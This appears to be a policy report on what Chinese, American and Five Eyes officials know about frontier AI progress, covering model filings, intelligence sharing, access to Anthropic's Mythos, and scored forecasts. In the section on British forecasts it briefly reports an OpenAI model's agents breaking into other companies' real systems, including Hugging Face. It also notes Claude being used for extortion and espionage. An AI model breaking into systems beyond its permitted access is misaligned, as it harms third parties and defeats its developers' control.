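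On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal leaves out technology that companies have already published and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Developers applying for a license may have to explain what their technology does, and officials could learn more from that than from a chatbot filing. But the controls also give developers a reason to reveal less, because a company that promotes an unreleased model to the ministry may lose the right to sell it abroad.

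### Zhipu's visitors

In an annex to their November 2026 report, the two House committees said people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that they had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means the information is plausible but not corroborated well enough for high confidence.

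The report does not say what the visitors discussed. They may have seen GLM-5.3, the model with strong hacking skills that Zhipu released in August. They may also have come to warn Zhipu about foreign hackers, or as customers, since the military had asked for Zhipu's models on an office network in an October 2024 notice. Any of these visits would have given the bureau some knowledge of the company, but only the first would have given it early knowledge of a model.

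According to Seyfferth (2026) on the German site Dr. Web, Bloomberg found that four of Zhipu's founders previously worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5 links to Chinese intelligence. They may have useful contacts from that project, but the funding does not show that Zhipu reports to the institute today.

Zhipu said in January 2025 that the US decision to add it to the Entity List had no factual basis. The Chinese government also rejects the broader American account. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither statement addresses the visits, which the committees had not yet made public.

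The military's other purchases look ordinary. In May 2026, it requested comments on software for a network with no internet connection, and the request named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. As with the earlier tenders, the PLA could download such models. Its notices cannot rule out secret access to better ones, because it would not advertise that access.

### How much Beijing really sees

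The House committees write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". In 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of covertly sending American users' data to the Communist Party. On this view, the filing system's formal limits hardly matter, because a security officer can walk into any company and ask for anything. That is probably true of a company the officer has already decided to investigate.

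It is less convincing as a description of what officials routinely know. The CAC handles public services, the Commerce Ministry handles exports, and the planning agency handles investment, while the security ministry and the PLA have their own concerns. No published rule requires them to combine their files on a developer. Beijing's goals also affect what officials ask. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices rather than build artificial general intelligence. An official with that goal would count the hospitals using a model and might never ask about automated research. The arrival of Mythos seems to have broadened officials' interests, since the October proposals covered systems that write malicious software on their own.

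The state's expertise in AI is uneven. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities were only starting to build a benchmark for testing the safety of AI models. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published tests of dangerous capabilities a year earlier, so the government has capable people to consult. It is unclear whether the CAC's provincial offices consult them.

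Regulators may miss something important in services they have already approved. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had been passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. It counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

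The CAC then summoned all seven companies and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, as The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported from unnamed sources. Officials visited both companies' offices to find out how serious the leak was. According to Sputnik, they worried that the requests had exposed military, police and business data to an American company. They presumably had not known about the practice earlier, or they would have stopped it. The investigation was still open on September 22, and neither company had commented publicly, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

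Two days before Anthropic's report, American agencies had said that Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns. Both accounts could be true, since a security ministry that welcomed the copying of American models might not have told the internet regulator, or might not have realized that the companies were using real customers' questions. The investigation could also be partly for show, but sending officials to question staff is a lot of effort for that purpose.

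### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

DeepSeek is a good test of these two views because officials would have learned little about it through most of the channels. Founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for the research and had bought its own chips, so DeepSeek did not depend on state investors or rented state computing. It also was not trying to sell itself to a foreign company. It did have a public chatbot, which Xinhua listed among the services that had completed the CAC's filing by March 2025.

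The earliest clear sign of high-level attention came on January 20, 2025, when Liang joined a small group of experts and executives at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, about a week before the shock in Washington. The invitation must have come before the release, so Beijing had noticed DeepSeek a little before most American officials did. It could have done so without inside information, because DeepSeek had published a preview of R1's reasoning in November and its V3 model in December, and both impressed specialists.

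Official attention to DeepSeek then increased sharply. Liang met Xi Jinping with other business leaders in February 2025, and The Information reported in March that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. Yet Anthropic says that DeepSeek sent Claude more than 12.1 million requests in 14 days in July 2026, and DeepSeek's regulator, the CAC, apparently learned of this from Anthropic, even though DeepSeek had been one of the most closely watched companies in China for 18 months.

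### The view from Washington

Chinese officials have more power over their developers than American officials have over theirs. They know more about who works at a company, where those people travel and who has invested, and they can demand internal documents that the CIA and NSA are usually not allowed to take. American officials may still know more about the best models, because their tests before release measure hacking ability, while the Chinese tests measure how cautiously a model handles political topics.

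Neither China nor the United States routinely collects information about automated research, though California's SB 53 covers the risks of internal use, which China's Interim Measures do not. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China was preparing safety standards that would apply from development to deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. China had not published a timetable. If the standards required companies to report on models still in training, the CAC would for the first time get regular information about models the public cannot use.

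## Sharing between the Five Eyes countries

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose agencies share more intelligence with each other than with any other country. If the NSA intercepts a message about an unreleased Chinese model, the other four governments can often read it. How much of the shared intelligence concerns AI developers is not public.

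### What the partners share by default

The partnership grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. In March 1946 American and British officials signed the agreement now known as UKUSA, and the other three countries joined over the next ten years. The text became public in 2010. Unless the parties agree on an exception, it commits them to exchange whatever they produce from foreign communications, including raw messages, codebreaking results and translations.

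The 1946 text of the agreement does not count the United States or the Commonwealth countries as foreign, so it would cover an intercepted email from an Alibaba executive but not one from an OpenAI executive. The partners also customarily avoid spying on each other's citizens and companies, though there have been exceptions.

No comparable agreement on human intelligence is public. The CIA and Britain's MI6 decide case by case what to pass on, and remove details that could identify a source. A report from inside a Chinese laboratory might reach a few readers in Washington and none in Ottawa. Governments usually share finished assessments more freely than source reports, but less freely than intercepts, because assessments can reveal what a government is worried about or planning.

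American analysts mark each report to show who may read it. "REL TO USA, FVEY" allows all five countries to read it, while "NOFORN" excludes all foreigners, including allies. "ORCON" requires readers to ask the agency that wrote the report before passing it on. In August 2025, CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had ordered the NOFORN marking for intelligence on peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. A report covering both a Chinese developer's progress and U.S. plans for new chip controls might well get the same marking.

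### What each country could add on AI

The United States has most of the leading developers and the largest signals intelligence agency. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and the AI Security Institute, which had about 100 employees in May, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million), probably over several years, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

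Some of the institute's staff came from British intelligence, including its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was GCHQ's top AI officer. The institute keeps much of its research private but works with Britain's security agencies, so its findings could reach the other four countries through GCHQ. However, the developers do not tell the institute how they trained their best models.

The other three partners' contributions are hard to document, but some can be guessed. Australia has long concentrated on Asia and the Pacific, and its intercepts might show which Chinese companies are renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Canada has many AI researchers and its own developer, Cohere. Its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), often coordinates foreign cyber operations with the other partners, according to CSE's *Transition binder for the Honourable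 David McGuinty, Minister of National Defence* (2025). New Zealand's agencies are much smaller, but even a few more analysts who read Chinese would help.

### Public cooperation since 2023

In October 2023 FBI director Christopher Wray hosted the heads of the other four countries' domestic security services in Palo Alto, California. It was the five chiefs' first public appearance together. They met technology executives, investors and academics, and talked mainly about Chinese theft of technology. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, estimated that Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The five services also published principles to help young companies protect their products, partnerships and growth. They announced nothing about sharing what they knew about foreign AI developers.

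In April 2024, cyber agencies from all five countries published joint advice on running AI systems securely, including how to protect a model's weights. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these agencies also share intelligence on cyber threats.

The national AI institutes deal with capabilities more directly. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, which led to their joint work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3. By September 2025 both institutes had access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A wider network of institutes, which began work in November 2024, included Canada and Australia but not New Zealand, as well as countries outside the Five Eyes such as Japan, France and Kenya.

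### The warning of June 2026

On June 22, 2026, six officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page appeal by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies to business leaders. They expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defense within months rather than years.

The appeal mostly advises companies to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. It also advises them to use AI for their own defense. The signatories acknowledged that these measures "are not new".

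| Country | Signatory | Organization | Access to Mythos Preview before the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Announced in early June |
| Canada | Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Confirmed on June 2 |
| New Zealand | Catriona Robinson | National Cyber Security Centre | Reported in mid-June |
| United Kingdom | Richard Horne | National Cyber Security Centre | Not public, but the AI Security Institute had it in April |
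| United States | Nick Andersen | CISA | None in April; later access not public |
| United States | David Imbordino | NSA Cybersecurity Directorate | The NSA had it in April |

Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) presented this as a warning from the alliance. The signatories were heads of cyber defense organizations, not heads of government or of the agencies' analytical branches, and they were giving advice, not an intelligence assessment. They cited no evidence, named no model, company, hostile country or attack, and did not explain exactly what would happen within months.

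The signatories of the warning could have used public evidence. In April the British institute had found that Mythos Preview could complete its simulated network attack, which no earlier model had done. On June 2 Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. The signatories may have relied on this forecast, on their own tests or on secret reports about models still in development. Readers could not tell which, so the warning gave them no new facts, though it added the agencies' authority to the public evidence.

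### How the allies learned about Mythos

Britain got its information about Mythos Preview from Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing in April, according to The New York Times. The institute published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement.

Canadian officials arranged to meet Anthropic on April 13, and AI minister Evan Solomon planned to meet the company the next day, according to *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks* (Karadeglija, 2026). Anthropic had announced the model the week before. In Australia, Anthropic briefed the Treasury and the Reserve Bank before it offered anyone access, according to Cyber Daily. A government spokesperson said in April that Australia was working with companies like Anthropic to learn about new vulnerabilities, according to *Australia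 working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (The Star, 2026).

New Zealand seems to have relied most on published material. On April 23, its cyber agency, the NCSC, issued *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), advice that refers to a recent Anthropic report and attributes the claims about the model's hacking ability to the company.

The public record suggests that Anthropic and its published report were these governments' main sources. None of them publicly credited the US government. The NSA may have briefed them in secret. A public advice sheet would not reveal that, and the Canadian meetings do not rule it out, since a government with a secret briefing would still want to question the company.

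Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for letting selected organizations use Mythos models to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 2, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Solomon confirmed the same day that Canada had access through its cyber center, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed its inclusion. Until then, only the American and British governments had received the model. New Zealand's access became public in mid-June, when Robinson said her agency expected to use it to better understand cyber threats, according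 to B2B News' *The kill switch is real*.

The Financial Times reported that the same expansion covered France, Germany, Sweden, India, Japan and several other countries. Five Eyes membership therefore gave Canada, Australia and New Zealand no obvious head start over those countries. Britain was about two months ahead of them all, probably because it had an institute that could tell Anthropic something useful about its model.

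### The American cut-off

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, which the British institute had helped test. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

The order contained no exception for allies. British officials lobbied for one, but an unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models were unaffected, so the allies apparently kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

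On June 26 the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), foreign partners still had to wait while the company discussed their access with the government.

It is unclear whether Washington warned its allies about the order. On June 24 a member of the public asked New Zealand's signals intelligence agency for its correspondence with Five Eyes partners on the subject. The agency extended its deadline for a decision to August 21, saying it needed to consult others (Marcus, 2026, *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*).

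Britain then lost part of its advantage. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarizes Financial Times reporting that Anthropic launched the model on September 1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, although comparable American organizations had received it. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

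According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. One missed model does not prove that Britain is losing its access. But Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that a tester that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory.

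### What holds sharing back

Commercial secrecy limits what British testers can pass on. A developer that gives them access to an unreleased model expects them to protect what they learn. If a test result were shared with Australian officials and then leaked to a competitor, the developer might refuse access to its next model. The testers could share only a general warning that a model's hacking ability had jumped, but Australian officials might then be unable to judge how reliable the warning was.

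The American rules on US persons also limit what the NSA and CIA can learn and share about American developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the early access in Executive Order 14409 puts Washington ahead of every ally and relies on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot inspect. The order neither forbids nor requires Washington to share its findings early.

Political disputes can interrupt cooperation that normally works well. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. On AI, Washington is more likely to be the one holding back. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared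 crisis. American officials could answer that each additional user increases the risk of a leak to China.

The cut-off also strengthened the case for allies to build their own AI. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design what they call Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Canada has been planning more computing power under its own control. If either country produced a leading model, its government would have a valuable commercial secret to keep from Washington. American agencies would want to know how good the model was, but spying on its developer would test the custom against spying on allied companies.

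### Partners outside the five

Some countries outside the alliance have done about as well at getting access to models as those inside it. The Financial Times' list for June included Japan, France and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. However, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still lacked Mythos 5.1, according to TNW. A proposal to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models came up at the G7 summit in June, but RUSI says the meeting with AI companies there produced nothing conclusive. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, a legal power that Britain lacks. But developers have been reluctant to give the office early access because it is also their regulator.

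## What published intelligence assessments have said about AI progress

American intelligence agencies must report to Congress every year on what they consider threats to the country. The National Intelligence Council drafts the unclassified version, the Annual Threat Assessment, with the other agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence presents it at hearings, usually in March. The assessment concentrates on the coming year. It would be an obvious place for the agencies to publish what they know about foreign AI developers, if they wanted to.

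### The assessments from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community used information available up to January 18 of that year, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its sections on China, Russia and technology do not mention generative AI. The agencies' only statement about Chinese AI was that China was rapidly improving its AI and data analysis and might extend their use abroad.

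The agencies were more specific about hardware. They thought that China "may now have" two exascale supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, and that it planned to build more by 2025. The trade press had described both machines in autumn 2021. The agencies also cited a forecast that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would grow from 11% in 2019 to 18% in 2025. In June 2024 the industry association SEMI expected the 2025 figure to be almost a third. SEMI may count capacity differently, but the 18% forecast was probably too low.

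A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) wrote that new models were moving AI "into its industrial age". The agencies listed possible consequences, including AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition. These companies had already ranked near the top of the US government's own face recognition tests since about 2018. The agencies did not discuss how good Chinese language models were, although a model from the Beijing startup 01.AI had led Hugging Face's ranking of open models the previous November.

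The 2025 assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) used information up to March 18, two months after DeepSeek's R1 had shocked officials in Washington. It described a boom in generative AI and "the rapid emergence of a large number" of Chinese models. But its China section did not name DeepSeek or any other AI company, or compare Chinese models with American ones. The section repeated the previous year's sentence on voice and image recognition word for word.

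The most quoted American intelligence judgment of 2025 was that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In American intelligence reports, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99%. Here it applies to whether the strategy exists, not whether it will succeed. China's State Council had publicly announced such a strategy in July 2017, when it published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

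In 2026, AI got its own section, about a page long, ahead of the regional sections. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". It repeated the 2030 aim, this time without a confidence term. It also wrote that people must keep control of the machines, that AI had influenced targeting in recent wars, and that China was spreading AI quickly at home and abroad.

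By then CAISI had published two comparisons of Chinese and American models, and Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of seven months, but the agencies gave no figure for the gap. Their section on cyber threats did not mention AI. The next month, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

The table lists twelve of the main statements about foreign AI and the hardware it needs.

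| Year | Statement | Publicly known at the time? | Specific enough to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | China is improving its AI and data analysis | Yes | No |
| 2023 | China may have two exascale computers and plans more by 2025 | Yes | Yes, but hard to check |
| 2023 | China will have 18% of chipmaking capacity in 2025 | Probably | Yes, and probably too low |
| 2024 | Chinese companies are world leaders in voice and image recognition | Yes | Barely |
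| 2024 | China can make 7-nanometer chips but will struggle to make advanced chips well in large numbers | Yes | Yes, and it held up through 2025 |
| 2024 | China will make 40% of 28-nanometer chips by 2025 | Probably | Yes, and about right |
| 2024 | Russia is learning to make deepfakes that fool experts | Perhaps not | No |
| 2025 | China has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030 | Yes | Barely |
| 2025 | China is experiencing a boom in generative AI | Yes | No |
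| 2025 | China's military probably plans to use language models for fake news and cyberattacks | Partly | Hard to check |
| 2026 | China is the most capable competitor | Yes | Barely |
| 2026 | China is driving the adoption of AI at scale | Yes | No |

Only four of the twelve statements are clearly specific enough to be proved wrong, and all four are about hardware. In 2025 the agencies put China's share of capacity for older logic chips at 39.3%, which supports their earlier 40% projection, although the 2025 figure is not limited to 28-nanometer chips.

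At most two of the twelve statements seem to go beyond public reporting, one on Russian deepfakes and one on the Chinese military's plans for language models. Even the second had some public basis, since Chinese military researchers had openly published papers about using generative AI to manipulate social media. Someone else might choose a slightly different twelve, but none of the AI passages for these years contains a measurable claim about what a Chinese model could do.

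### What officials added

Agency heads are sometimes more specific in testimony than in the written assessments. According to the 2024 written assessment, Russia's influence operators "may use" generative AI. At the hearing, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, testified that Russia was already using AI tools to influence opinion on Ukraine, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). CIA director William Burns added that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire attacks by individuals. These details showed how adversaries used AI but revealed nothing about foreign developers' progress.

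In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, Haines's successor as Director of National Intelligence, told senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). The written cyber section had left this out. She gave the example of "cyber actors" who had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. This closely matches a case Anthropic published that same month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organizations. If it was the same case, Gabbard's most concrete example came from a company's public report.

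Defense One reported that China ran the extortion, but Gabbard does not mention China in that passage of the transcript, and Anthropic blamed a criminal. The article may have confused this case with a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, which Anthropic revealed in November 2025. That campaign would have been a stronger example for Gabbard because Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

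The next day, Gabbard gave House members much the same speech, but included the 2030 aim that the Senate version had omitted (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the agencies' assessment had changed between the two speeches.

The December 2025 edition of the Defense Department's annual report on China's military is more direct about models. It states that Chinese progress on language and reasoning models in 2024 had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones, according to DefenseScoop. The claim was correct, but Stanford University's AI Index had published figures showing the same narrowing eight months earlier, in April 2025.

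### Britain's dated forecasts

British officials have published forecasts that are easier to score. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, they released *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, a short paper on what criminals, terrorists and hostile states might do with AI. The paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

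Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed in January 2024 with an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats over the next two years. The assessment combined classified intelligence with information from industry, academic papers and open sources. A second assessment, published in May 2025, covered the period to 2027.

British analysts use a published scale that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "likely" means 55 to 75%, and "almost certain" means 95 to 100%. Readers can therefore measure the accuracy of these forecasts with a Brier score, a standard method. The score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.

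The table uses the middle of each range.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023: AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | 30% | No known case | 0.09 |
| UK government, 2023: AI is likely to help create faster, larger and more effective cyberattacks by 2025 | 65% | Yes, if 2025 itself counts | 0.12 |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | 97.5% | Probably | 0.00 |
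| NCSC, January 2024: more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks are unlikely before 2025 | 30% | No known case | 0.09 |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish are unlikely by 2027 | 30% | Arguably yes, in 2026 | 0.49 |

The average is about 0.16, which is better than guessing, but five forecasts are too few to measure skill. Several of the outcomes are also debatable. The wording of the second forecast comes from CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, and the best evidence that it came true is the extortion case of August 2025. If "by 2025" meant before 2025 began, the evidence would be much weaker.

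The third forecast looks almost exactly right. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. However, nobody has measured how much AI contributed to that increase, and some of it would have happened without AI.

The last forecast matters most for judging how well officials anticipated AI progress. Eleven months after its publication, Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated network attack without human help. OpenAI's internal model then broke into other companies' real systems. The NCSC could fairly reply that the break-in was an accident at a developer and that its forecast concerned attacks by criminals and states. If the break-in does not count, the forecast scores 0.09 so far and the average falls to about 0.08. Even then, the NCSC was wrong about how soon the capability would exist, although its forecast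 about criminals and states using it has not yet proved wrong.

Some British forecasts cannot be scored. The 2023 paper also predicted that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which was very unlikely to be wrong. Neither the paper nor the NCSC's assessments forecast how good a particular company's models would become. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 was even vaguer, because it gave a rough date but no probability.

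### Why the published version reveals so little

A precise public statement can expose its source, just as a precise warning to a company can. If the NSA had read the test scores of DeepSeek's best internal model, the agencies would probably say publicly only that China was making rapid progress, which they could also say without having seen the scores.

A vague assessment is therefore very weak evidence that the agencies are poorly informed. Suppose they would publish a vague paragraph 95% of the time if they were well informed about Chinese developers and 99% of the time if they were not. A reader who initially put the chance that they were poorly informed at 50% would raise it to only 51% after reading the paragraph (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). These percentages are invented, but similar ones would give almost the same result.

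The agencies draw on secret collection, open sources and the private sector, according to the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Gabbard, 2025). The published assessments do not attribute most of their judgments to any of these, so readers cannot tell where those judgments came from.

The foreword to the 2025 assessment, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2025)* (2025), calls the document a "coordinated evaluation". Negotiation between agencies makes the wording vaguer. If one agency thought China was six months behind the United States in AI and another thought it was eighteen, both could agree to call China "the most capable competitor".

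The agencies sometimes publish their disagreements. In the 2024 assessment, they reported that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought COVID-19 most likely had a natural origin, the FBI and the Energy Department suspected a laboratory, and the CIA and another agency were undecided. The passages on AI include no such dissent, perhaps because they make few claims that an agency would dispute.

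Political leaders influence what the assessment puts first and what it leaves out. The 2023 assessment, written under President Biden, opened with China and had a chapter on climate change. The 2026 assessment opens with the Mexican border, has no climate chapter, and credits President Trump with "sealing" the border. Gabbard told both committees that its structure followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

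Officials can also face personal pressure. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, shortly after the release of an assessment that contradicted the White House about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said it was removing politics from intelligence. There is no public evidence that anyone altered a judgment on AI for political reasons, but the dismissal may make analysts more careful about what they write.

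### Criticism of the 2026 assessment

Defense One criticized the 2026 assessment and the Senate hearing for lacking meaningful discussion of AI in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy. All three had received attention in 2024. The article linked the omission to Republican efforts to dismantle programs against misinformation. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing rather than evidence of how officials drafted the assessment.

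In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, gave the cyber analysis a strong grade overall but objected that the agencies hedged on specific cyber operations already under way. They approved of the technology section because it treated AI and quantum computing as ways to make hostile operations more powerful. They also thought the assessment was strategically sounder than the administration's National Security Strategy.

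Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw the greater prominence of AI as a sign that Washington now treats computing as a main component of national power. That is a fair reading of the prominence the agencies gave AI, but they still said little about foreign progress in it.

The foreword partly defends the agencies' omissions. It warns against treating every problem as a direct threat and says the council can give policymakers more information in a classified setting. A short public document also cannot cover everything.

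This does not explain why the agencies left out results the government had already published. They could have cited CAISI's comparisons without endangering a source. They could also have named Chinese developers, as the NSA and the FBI did six months later in the distillation advisory.

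## Whether governments saw major advances before the public did

The public record has usable dates for only a few major advances. American officials learned of some American models before the public did, because the developers told them. There is no public evidence that spying gave American officials early notice of a Chinese model.

The table gives the earliest date that anyone has made public. Officials may have known sooner in secret.

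| Episode | When the developer had it | When officials are known to have learned | How they learned | When the public learned | What officials did with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | January 2023 | Demonstration by the company | March 14, 2023 | Nothing known |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In internal use from February 24, 2026 | By March 29, 2026 | Private warnings from the company | Late March (its existence), April 7 (test results) | Called the heads of AI and security companies |
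| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | Not public; a White House briefing was planned by July 26 | Not public | By July 26, 2026 | No known lead |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Not public | No sign of knowledge before release | Tests of the released model | June 2026 | No known lead |

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). More than 50 experts eventually took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risks. Bill Gates has written that he watched the model pass a biology exam that September. Experts on nuclear risks often advise governments, so officials may have heard about the model informally, but there is no public record of an official seeing it in 2022.

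The first dated contact was in January 2023, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman previewed GPT-4 for members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In February the company's leaders showed it to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. She used it to write a speech she found "alarmingly close" to her own prose, according to Henshall's *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*.

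When OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, it had had the model for about seven months, and officials had known about it for at most the last two. OpenAI showed it to them during what the Times called a "lobbying blitz", and chose the audience, the date and what to demonstrate. A cabinet secretary who sees a chatbot write a good speech learns little about whether it can help someone make a weapon, which the outside experts had been testing for months.

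Some members of the public were using GPT-4 by then without knowing it. Microsoft began letting people try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, and revealed on March 14 that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. No known government action resulted from the early demonstrations. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in early May, seven weeks after GPT-4's release.

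### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published its test results six weeks later, on April 7, in its *System Card* (2026).

On March 29, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on April 10 that the warnings had begun "at least a month ago", but it attributed this to Axios, whose report was only 12 days old. Fortune's account is therefore weak evidence that the warnings began earlier.

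The public was not far behind. A few days before the Axios report, Fortune had revealed the model's existence from a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left publicly accessible. Officials still had at least nine days' warning before the full results came out. Some may have had better evidence than a briefing, since Anthropic's report says that government organizations were among the outside testers, though it does not say when they started.

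Before Anthropic gave its partners the model, US officials held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and two security companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, which cites CNBC. Anthropic also briefed CISA and CAISI on how the model could help attackers and defenders, a company official told Defense One (2026).

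But CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, did not get full access to the model until about June. Even then, the White House had not clearly told it how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026). Politics was one reason for the slow response. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the subject had become a "hot potato" for officials because of the administration's fight with Anthropic. Earlier notice would probably not have helped CISA much while that fight continued.

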